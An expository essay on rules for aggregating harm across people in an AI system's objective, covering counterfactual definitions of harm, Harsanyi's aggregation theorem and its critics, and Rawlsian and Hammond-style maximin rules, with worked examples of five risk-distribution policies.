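# Aggregating harm across people in an AI system's objective: total harm, the worst-off, priority and fair chances

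## Harm, risk and the people an AI system affects

Harm aggregation is the problem of deciding which option is worse overall when the options harm different people, to different degrees and with different probabilities. Governments have long faced it when setting speed limits or drafting soldiers. Engineers now face it too, because someone has to specify what an AI system should aim for when it can shift risk from one person to another. Examples include a self-driving car, a program that recommends drug doses and a chatbot with millions of users.

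Some of the documents that guide AI systems leave the matter to judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists factors that bear on how much weight a possible harm should get, including its probability, its severity, the number of people it affects and their vulnerability. The model has to weigh these factors case by case. The list doesn't settle whether a one-in-four risk to each of four people is better or worse than certain injury to one of them. Settling that requires a rule, and stating the rule requires a few terms from decision theory and welfare economics.

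### Utility, expectation and social welfare

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, and decision theorists today mostly read it as a measure of what that person prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, and is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep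 their order, but leaving the umbrella at home would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

Comparing utilities between people is harder. If Alice's utilities record Alice's preferences and Bob's record Bob's, nothing makes her 10 equal to his 10, just as nothing makes an A in differential equations equal to an A in basket weaving, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. Rules for weighing one person's harm against another's depend on the assumption that some such comparison makes sense, which is called interpersonal comparability.

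A social welfare function is a formula that turns a list of individual utilities into one number for ranking options. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.5 each. Adding the utilities ranks the unequal option first, 1.2 to 1, while counting only the lower utility in each option ranks the equal option first, 0.5 to 0.2.

When there is risk, one can apply such a formula ex ante, to each person's expected utility before the risk is resolved, or ex post, to what people end up with in each possible outcome, and then average the results over the outcomes. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug for two patients and tosses a coin to decide who gets it, where treatment is worth 1 and going without is worth 0. Ex ante the patients are equal, because each has an expected utility of 0.5. Ex post they are as unequal as they could be, because one gets 1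 and the other 0 however the coin lands.

### Harm against a default

Harm is different from low utility. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot and so harms someone who is still rich. The most widely accepted definition is comparative, and says that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. AI researchers have adopted versions of this definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of an AI's decision against a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the people for whom the action that is better on average is worse than the alternative.

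The comparative definition can count a failure to benefit someone as harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to call him a victim. They propose a default utility, so that an outcome can count as harm only if it falls below that level. Robin had no claim to the clubs, so his default is not having them. If he is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season, the default is higher and the case for calling it harm is stronger. They offer no general method for setting the default and think a definition should expose disagreement about it.

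A second difficulty arises when something else would have caused the same harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so on the comparative definition the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and then consider what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so on their account the heart attack caused his death.

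Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the two ideas into a quantity. Take the utility u(o) of the actual outcome, the utility u(o′) of the outcome that some other action would have brought about under this causal test, and the default d. The harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using whichever alternative makes the figure largest. In words, harm is how far a person falls short of the default, or of the best that another choice could have achieved if that is lower. A diner with $30 in her wallet, in a restaurant where $20 is the customary tip, does most for the waiter by handing over all of it. But any tip from $20 upwards does him zero harm.

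When more people are involved, doing the most good and doing the least harm can require different decisions about who lives. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ to survive, and no organs are available elsewhere. Kidnapping Billy and harvesting his organs would kill him and save the five, so a hospital that maximised total utility would do it. Beckers and colleagues set the default for all six people as continuing in their current state of health. Relative to that default, harvesting harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody, so a hospital that minimised harm would leave him alone.

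This result depends heavily on the default. "Current state of health" has to mean the course each patient is already on, even if that patient is dying. If the default were survival instead, the same formula would count refusing to operate as harming five people by a full unit each, and operating as harming one person by one unit. Minimising harm would then also favour the kidnapping.

The same thing happens with a single patient. Medication keeps her stable at utility 0.5, while surgery restores her to 1 but kills her with a small probability p. If her default is full health, the medication harms her by 0.5 and the surgery has an expected harm of only p, so surgery is less harmful. If she has grown used to the medication and her default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and colleagues like this result because it captures the thought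 that one should not gamble when a good enough outcome is guaranteed. But it also rules out the surgery however small p is, which looks like a defect when the risk of death is one in a million.

### Two treatments, two counts of harm

Two careful definitions of harm can give very different results in the same medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, so the treatments have the same expected utility. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still systematically prefer Treatment 1.

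In the model, patients have three independent traits. Half are robust enough to recover on their own, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Harm can be measured only against a default action, which here is no treatment. The patients who die after Treatment 1 are resistant and not robust, so they would have died anyway, and the treatment harms 0% of patients. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10% of patients.

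Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% who die after it, because the drug itself kills them, whether or not the disease would have killed them later.

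| | Patients who die | Harmed, per Richens and colleagues | Harmed, per Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The entire difference between 16% and 20% comes from the 4% of patients whom no option could have saved. These patients die from the disease under Treatment 1 and from the drug under Treatment 2.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment looks better than giving Treatment 2, which saves 30 more people in every hundred. By their own method, doing nothing harms 46% of these patients. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a baseline for comparison, not a recommendation, and that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo. On that view, a drug that works less well than its rival is less beneficial,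 not harmful. They also want a system to maximise a harm-penalised utility, U − λh, rather than minimise harm alone. Here U is the ordinary utility, h is the harm, and λ sets how averse to harm the system should be. If survival is worth 1, doing nothing scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 2 falls behind only when λ is above 3. This answers most of the objection, but somebody has to choose λ.

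They also give a counterexample to the causal test. A soldier is drowning, and two enemy sharpshooters are watching the river. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead. He would have died either way. But the test holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, the same step that gave the right answer about the heart attack. With that fact fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the test gives the strange result that the officer harmed him.

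With more than two options, comparing them in pairs by the share of patients who would do worse can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a hypothetical example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant strain. Strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones. A doctor who switched whenever harm did not outweigh benefit would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared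 with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a loss of expected utility, which cannot produce a circle. Comparing every option with the same default would also prevent the circle, since each option would then have a single score.

### Five policies

Even if the default is settled and each person's harm is a number, we still have to decide how to combine different people's harms. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy by a list (p1, ..., pn), where pi is the probability that person i, one of the n people affected, suffers a unit of harm. We call this list a risk profile. We first have to choose whom to include in it. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, includes people whom a system affects only indirectly.

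Heidari and colleagues imagine one unit of harm that has to fall on somebody among 100 people. Bob could bear it for certain, Bob and Chloe could toss a coin for it, or all 100 could enter a lottery with a 1% chance each. The total expected harm is 1 in each case, but the policies still strike people as quite different. The American military draft had the same structure. The size of the army fixed the sum of the probabilities, but officials could change how the risk was spread. They first left every man uncertain between the ages of 18 and 26, then concentrated the risk on those aged 20.

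A case with four people, A to D, is enough to distinguish the main rules. Each person has utility 1 if unharmed and 0 if harmed. The default utility is 1 and the policy causes any harm that occurs, so harm equals lost utility and the disputes about defaults don't affect the case.

| Policy | What happens | Risk profile | Summed expected harm | Chance that nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A is harmed for certain | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
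| Lottery | Exactly one person, drawn at random, is harmed | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0 |
| Shared Fate | All four are harmed with probability 0.25, otherwise nobody | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cheaper Single | A is harmed with probability 0.8 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wider Spread | Each person is harmed independently with probability 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.2 | 0.24 |

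Each of the four people faces the same risk under Lottery as under Shared Fate, so none of them has a reason to prefer one to the other when considering only their own prospects. But Lottery always harms one person and spares the other three, while under Shared Fate either all four people are harmed or none are. Wider Spread is worse than Lottery for every person ex ante, but about a quarter of the time it harms nobody, which never happens under Lottery.

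The rules an AI system could use to choose among the five options fall into four families. The first minimises the sum of expected harms, and its best-known defence is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Maximin rules make the worst-off person as well off as possible, and a variant called leximin breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, and so on. Prioritarian rules add up utilities after transforming them so that a loss counts for more when it falls on someone worse off. Ex ante egalitarian rules favour more equal expected utilities across people, even when the final outcomes are no more equal.

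## Adding up expected harm

The rule that minimises summed expected harm selects Cheaper Single, at 0.8, and ranks Wider Spread last. Single, Lottery and Shared Fate tie at 1. The total doesn't depend on who bears the risk, or on whether the harms arrive together or separately.

Many people find at least one of those ties hard to accept, so the rule needs an argument, which it lacked for a long time. Utilitarians hold that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum without explaining why. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) find in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare took the summing for granted too. Harsanyi (1955) supplied an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic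 Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

### The aggregation theorem

Take a set of possible outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of the lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This condition is known as Pareto indifference.

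"Society" can be any decision-maker who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf. The axioms require the ranking to be transitive and complete, which means that it covers every pair of lotteries. It must also be continuous, which means roughly that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The last axiom, independence, requires that if X is at least as good as Y, mixing both with the same chance of a third lottery Z leaves that ranking unchanged.

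Any ranking that satisfies the axioms has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. This gives every outcome a number, such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected number is higher. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the ratios between gaps are not. The theorem, in the form that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give it, is that for any such functions u1, ..., un for the individuals and U for society, there are constants a1, ..., an and b with

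U = a1u1 + a2u2 + ... + anun + b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove a version in which two people receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale running from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s, defined the same way. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The question is how good it is, on society's scale, to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

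Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither cares which toss takes place, so by Pareto indifference society doesn't care either. Write V for society's utility, with Ann's fruit first. Because society also ranks lotteries by expected utility,

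½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

So the value of giving both people their fruit is the value of giving Ann hers plus the value of giving Bob his. If Bob always gets a coconut, only Ann's preferences matter, and she regards the apple as equivalent to a chance a of a banana. Hence V(apple, coconut) = wa, where w = V(banana, coconut). Similarly, V(coconut, strawberry) = vs, where v = V(coconut, banana). Adding these gives V(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

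The same reasoning explains the ties among the five policies. Lottery and Shared Fate give everyone the same 0.25 risk, so Pareto indifference alone makes them equally good. Lottery is also an even mixture of four outcomes, each with a different person harmed. If society considers those outcomes equally bad, the expected utility axioms imply that the mixture is as bad as any one of them, so Lottery ties with Single. Together, these ties imply that certain harm to one person is as bad as a one-in-four chance of harm to all four. It follows, without assuming that harms add up, that harm to four people is four times as bad as harm to one.

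Anyone who rejects a tie therefore has to reject an assumption. Someone who ranks Lottery and Shared Fate differently must give up Pareto indifference. Someone who prefers Lottery to Single, but thinks harm to A is no worse than harm to B, C or D, must give up independence for society, as the economist Peter Diamond proposed doing in 1967.

Both assumptions are hard to give up. If everyone is indifferent and society still has a preference, that preference must be based on something other than the interests of its people, perhaps what Harsanyi called the interests of "a superindividual state". Independence is hard to reject because if two policies have the same consequences when it rains and differ only when it doesn't, what happens in the rain seems to be no reason to choose one over the other. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, counted this idea, the sure-thing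 principle, among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". The theorem does need everyone to agree on the probabilities. McCarthy notes in *Probability in Ethics* that without such agreement, respecting unanimity can favour a prospect that is guaranteed to turn out worse.

### Positive and equal weights

The three assumptions allow a weight to be zero or negative. For example, a society that ranked all lotteries in the opposite order to Ann, and ignored everybody else, would satisfy them with a weight of −1 on Ann. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows that stronger versions of the Pareto condition rule this out. If society must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If society must also rank the first lottery strictly higher whenever everyone ranks it at least as high and someone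 strictly prefers it, every weight is positive. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, adds that the weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

As long as every weight is positive, Lottery ranks above Wider Spread because everyone's risk is lower, and Cheaper Single ranks above Single because A's risk is lower and nobody else's is higher. The ranking of Cheaper Single against Lottery depends on how much A's harm counts compared with the others'.

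Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes how Ann's units compare with Bob's. Even then, the assumptions allow society to give Ann twice Bob's weight. Mongin argues that making the weights equal requires a symmetry condition, which strictly speaking can't be stated for a single fixed list of utility functions. He therefore considers a rule that ranks the options for every possible list. He also assumes that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two options, which keeps the weights the same whatever people want. One can then meaningfully require that swapping two people's utilities leaves society's ranking unchanged, and this makes their weights equal.

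So the theorem gives a weighted sum, and getting an unweighted total requires a separate commitment to impartiality. In the running example, a fairly small difference in weights changes the ranking. If harm to A counts for more than about 1.36 times as much as harm to anyone else, Lottery and Shared Fate rank above Cheaper Single.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, first published in 1953, assumes impartiality from the start. You rank policies without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being each person affected. When you imagine being Bob for certain, you adopt Bob's preferences. If your own preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, the value you put on a policy is the average of everyone's expected utilities. For a fixed population, ranking by this average is the same as ranking by the total. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of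 utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates", since any other weighting would get the odds wrong.

An observer with a one-in-four chance of being each of the four people faces these risks:

| Policy | Observer's chance of harm | Summed expected harm if A counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.25 | 2 |
| Lottery | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Shared Fate | 0.25 | 1.25 |
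| Cheaper Single | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wider Spread | 0.3 | 1.5 |

This impartial observer argument is easier to grasp than the theorem, but it assumes more. The observer has to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, so the argument assumes interpersonal comparability from the start. It also treats a moral question about several people as a prudential question about one. An observer who chooses Cheaper Single accepts a 20% risk in exchange for an 80% chance of being unharmed. A, who has to live under the policy, is not offered that trade. One can accept that the observer chooses rationally and still doubt that the choice settles what is best for four separate people. Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem less informative about the nature of morality, but he valued it because its philosophical assumptions were "almost trivial", in a passage Mongin quotes.

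### What the utilities measure

In the best-known objection to both arguments, the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that what Harsanyi added up is well-being.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is constructed from a ranking of gambles. Suppose we could measure Ann's and Bob's well-being in some other way, and each one's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was the square root of their well-being. Each would then be indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. Suppose also that one option gives Ann 100 and Bob 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is higher in the first, 100 to 72, so a classical utilitarian would choose it. But the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is higher in the second, 12 to 10, so a society that satisfied all of Harsanyi's assumptions with equal weights would choose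 that one. In terms of well-being, that society follows a prioritarian rule.

Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish two objections to the theorem. Sen objects that it has no independent notion of well-being for social welfare to be the sum of, so it yields "only linearity". Weymark objects that even the linearity is an artefact. We could replace each person's utilities with any increasing function of them without changing that person's ranking of outcomes. Society's ranking would also stay the same, but its formula would no longer be a plain sum.

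This dispute has little effect on the five policies, because each person has only two possible utilities, 0 and 1, and applying the same increasing function to everyone just relabels those two levels. The dispute starts to matter when harms vary in severity, such as when a system has to weigh one death against several broken arms.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to Sen by introducing a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured on a scale defined without reference to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. It also still ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. If outcomes are varied enough, two sums can produce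 the same ranking only if their terms are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. The utilitarian's well-being scale must therefore already be a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. A prioritarian could start from the sum of the square roots of well-being, assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in the same way, and conclude by the same steps that the square roots are the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This conclusion and the utilitarian's can't both be true of the same people, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either. It does show that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions for risky choices can't measure well-being on a scale other than von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

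Greaves replies to Sen and Weymark differently, by questioning whether there was ever another scale for well-being. If you are moving cube-shaped packages, whether a package twice as big needs a door twice as wide depends on what "twice as big" means. It does if the phrase means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and the ordinary meaning of "big" doesn't determine which is meant. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, and sometimes that one improvement was much larger than another, but their usage didn't pick out a single numerical scale. On this view, Harsanyi proposed a way of making the word precise, much as physicists did when they stipulated that "mass" would mean rest mass, and then showed that utilitarianism, so understood, followed from his assumptions.

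Greaves considers rival scales, such as one that counts the intermediate states of pleasure between two experiences. If "well-being" had always meant that, the critics would be right. But there might be many such states between two experiences that differ very little in importance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale at least reflects how much a difference matters, because it comes from judgments about which risks are worth taking. Greaves calls her conclusion about what "well-being" meant tentative, and she concedes that Harsanyi established only weighted utilitarianism.

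If Greaves is right, Fleurbaey and Mongin have answered a question that had no definite content. She calls their extra well-being functions "just so much uninterpreted mathematics". Sen would reply, as a character does in a dialogue he wrote, that the numbers reflect his own introspection about levels and gaps in welfare. Greaves answers that feeling you understand a question doesn't guarantee that it has an answer. That seems right, but people also seem able to judge that one loss is far worse than another without thinking about gambles. Those who trust such judgments will still want to know why their attitudes to risk should fix the scale.

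### When unanimity nearly holds

No real decision-maker satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly, so it is of little practical use unless its conclusion still roughly holds under small violations. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that it does when the expected utility axioms are kept and the Pareto condition is relaxed. Under the relaxed condition, when everyone finds x at least as good as y, society may still prefer y, provided that its utility for y is higher by at most some amount ε. Society's utility function then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, for every option. The bound is ε/2 because the gap between the two functions varies by at most ε across all options, so adding a suitable constant centres it on zero.

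Suppose society's utility is roughly minus the number of people harmed, which runs from −4 to 0, and ε is 0.1. If the nearest weighted sum has equal weights, each of the five policies scores within 0.05 of its summed expected harm. The three-way tie may break, but Cheaper Single stays ahead because it leads the next policies by 0.2. Whether ε is small depends on the whole range of society's utilities. If ε were 4 here, the weights could all be zero and the result would be uninformative. Nascimento keeps the expected utility axioms, so the result won't reassure someone who objects to independence.

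### The theorem in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have used the theorem to argue about what a system that serves many people should maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning before criticising it. If the humans satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the AI system is required to satisfy them too and to prefer one prospect to another whenever all the humans do, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that don't depend on the outcome. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* replaces Harsanyi's society with a "friendly AI". CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want on reflection. If that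 aim has to satisfy the axioms, the theorem implies that designers can choose only the weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the argument's premises. People may be unable to rank some options, such as two very different careers, and someone with gaps in her ranking has no single utility function to contribute to the sum. They also deny that a rational agent, human or artificial, has to satisfy the expected utility axioms. Comparing utilities between people also needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.

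Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry about the data. The theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, but developers collect answers to all sorts of questions. In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers might fairly estimate the users' immediate enjoyment, but it is a poor guide to what they would think is right once they had considered the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving the writers a veto.

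Their remaining objections are practical and political. A single system that inferred everyone's preferences and planned for the total would face the calculation problems that economists have long identified in central planning. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, and building it would concentrate enormous power. They prefer many AI systems, each following norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role.

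These objections bear on different claims. If preferences have gaps, the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. The trouble with central planning is a reason not to build a machine that maximises the sum, but it leaves open whether the sum ranks outcomes correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge the results. Negotiated norms would also have to cover cases like the five policies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want self-driving cars to follow the rules of the road, but those rules don't settle whether an unavoidable risk should fall on one cyclist or be divided among four. Whoever negotiates a norm for that case will need some way to compare the two risk profiles.

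## Protecting the worst-off person first

A maximin rule applied to each person's own risk ranks options only by the highest risk anyone faces, so it would divide the danger among four cyclists instead of leaving it all with one, even if dividing it raised the total somewhat. Its main attraction is that a decision-maker can justify the choice to the person who does worst, because every alternative would have left somebody at least as badly off. Someone who minimises the sum can't give A this justification, because A faces a risk of 0.8 under Cheaper Single, and Lottery would have kept everyone's risk at 0.25.

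Maximin is defective because it ranks policies only by the utility of the worst-off person. If one policy is certain to harm A and another is certain to harm all four people, the worst-off person has utility 0 under both, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin breaks the tie using the second worst-off person's utility, which is 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second, so it ranks the first policy higher.

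### Rawls's argument

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes the best-known philosophical case for maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents, religion and values. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, Rawls's parties don't assume an equal chance of being anyone. They know they will need liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect, whatever they turn out to value.

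The parties compare Rawls's principles with the principle of maximising average utility. Rawls's principles guarantee equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They also include the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Maximising average utility guarantees none of this, and might let a majority restrict a minority's religion if the majority gained enough.

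Rawls thinks the parties should choose the principles whose worst outcome is best, for three reasons. They have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. His principles guarantee a minimum they can accept, and they care relatively little about gains above it. The alternatives could leave them in positions they couldn't accept, and the choice is permanent. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role, so the argument depends mostly on how bad the worst outcomes are. He says that someone who would risk the right to practise her religion for an uncertain gain doesn't know what it means to have conscientious beliefs.

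Critics reply that only very risk-averse people would choose this way. Rawls answers that the parties don't know their own attitudes to risk, and that caution can make sense even for people who aren't cautious by nature, as when they insure their homes. Even someone who loves gambling has reason to avoid a repressive society that bans it.

Rawls intended the argument to have a narrow scope. He wrote that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he also warned that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He meant the difference principle to govern the basic structure of society, including its main political and economic institutions, not every decision made within them.

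His three conditions also fail for the five policies. The probabilities are known. Each policy can leave somebody with utility 0, so none guarantees everyone an acceptable minimum, and all five have the same worst outcome. Anyone who wants to use maximin to choose among them needs a different argument.

### Hammond's equity condition

Economists have supplied one that starts from conflicts between two people. Suppose options x and y are equally good for everyone except Ann and Bob, and that

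Ann's utility in y < Ann's utility in x < Bob's utility in x < Bob's utility in y.

Suppose Ann is worse off than Bob under both x and y, but she does better under x and he does better under y. Hammond's equity condition, named after the economist Peter Hammond, requires society to side with Ann. In the strict form used by d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, x must be better than y. If y gives Ann 0.1 and Bob 0.9, while x gives them 0.11 and 0.2, society must choose x, even though Ann gains 0.01 and Bob loses 0.7.

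The condition mentions only two people, but repeated use of it makes many people pay for one person's small gain. Start with utilities of 0.1 for Ann and 0.9 each for Bob, Chloe and Dan:

1. (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9)
2. (0.11, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9)
3. (0.12, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9)
4. (0.13, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

Each step gives Ann 0.01 and takes 0.7 from one other person, so the condition ranks each list above the one before it. If society's ranking is transitive, the last list is better than the first, although total utility has fallen from 2.8 to 0.73. The same reasoning would apply with a million people in Bob's position and smaller gains for Ann at each step.

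D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with three others. These are that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those options, that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that it makes no difference which person has which utility. Hammond shows more generally in *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) that a rule that is equitable in every two-person conflict is equitable in the same sense everywhere, provided people's utilities can take any pattern. Leximin needs only comparisons of who is worse off, not of how much each person gains or loses.

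The theorem is a good argument for leximin if the two-person condition is more obvious than leximin itself. The condition sets no limit on how much Bob loses or how little Ann gains, although it looks more modest than leximin because only Bob has to lose anything. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves describe it as "extremist". Hammond later switched to defending the maximisation of the expected sum of individual welfare, in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), where he also says that much of his earlier work relied on comparisons between people without making clear what those comparisons meant.

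### Three maximin rules for risky choices

Hammond's condition compares people's utilities, but it doesn't determine who counts as the worst-off when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. Engineers who build maximin into the training of a language model or the planning of a self-driving car must choose which of at least three rules they mean by it.

Write h₁, ..., hₙ for the harms that people suffer, which depend on chance. Ex ante maximin works out each person's expected harm and minimises the largest of these figures:

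maxᵢ E[hᵢ].

Ex post maximin finds the worst-off person's harm in each possible outcome, averages over the outcomes, and minimises the result:

E[maxᵢ hᵢ].

Under the third rule, only the worst-off person in the worst possible outcome counts, however unlikely that outcome is. Fleurbaey (2006) calls this rule "doubly maximin" in *Assessing risky social decisions*.

| Policy | Largest individual risk | Expected harm of whoever ends up worst off | Harm to the worst-off person in the worst outcome |
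|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared Fate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cheaper Single | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wider Spread | 0.3 | 0.76 | 1 |

Lottery is joint best under the ex ante rule and joint worst under the ex post rule. Before the draw, nobody's risk is above 0.25. But the draw always picks somebody, and that person ends up with utility 0. The ex post score depends on the worst-off person's harm in each of the four outcomes. Under Lottery that harm is always one full unit, so Lottery scores the same as Single. Under Shared Fate, nobody is harmed three-quarters of the time, so the ex post score is only 0.25.

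The two scores are equal whenever one person does at least as badly as everyone else in every outcome. This is true of A under Single and Cheaper Single, and of everyone under Shared Fate. When chance decides who does worst, the ex post score can be much higher. Under Wider Spread, for example, everyone escapes harm about 24% of the time, and the worst-off person suffers harm the other 76%.

Leximin doesn't break any of the ties in the first two columns. Lottery and Shared Fate give everyone the same individual risk, so they remain tied when leximin compares the people after the worst-off. Fleurbaey's ex post leximin compares the expected utility of the worst-off, then of the second worst-off, and so on. It can't separate Single and Lottery either, because both end with one person harmed and three unharmed.

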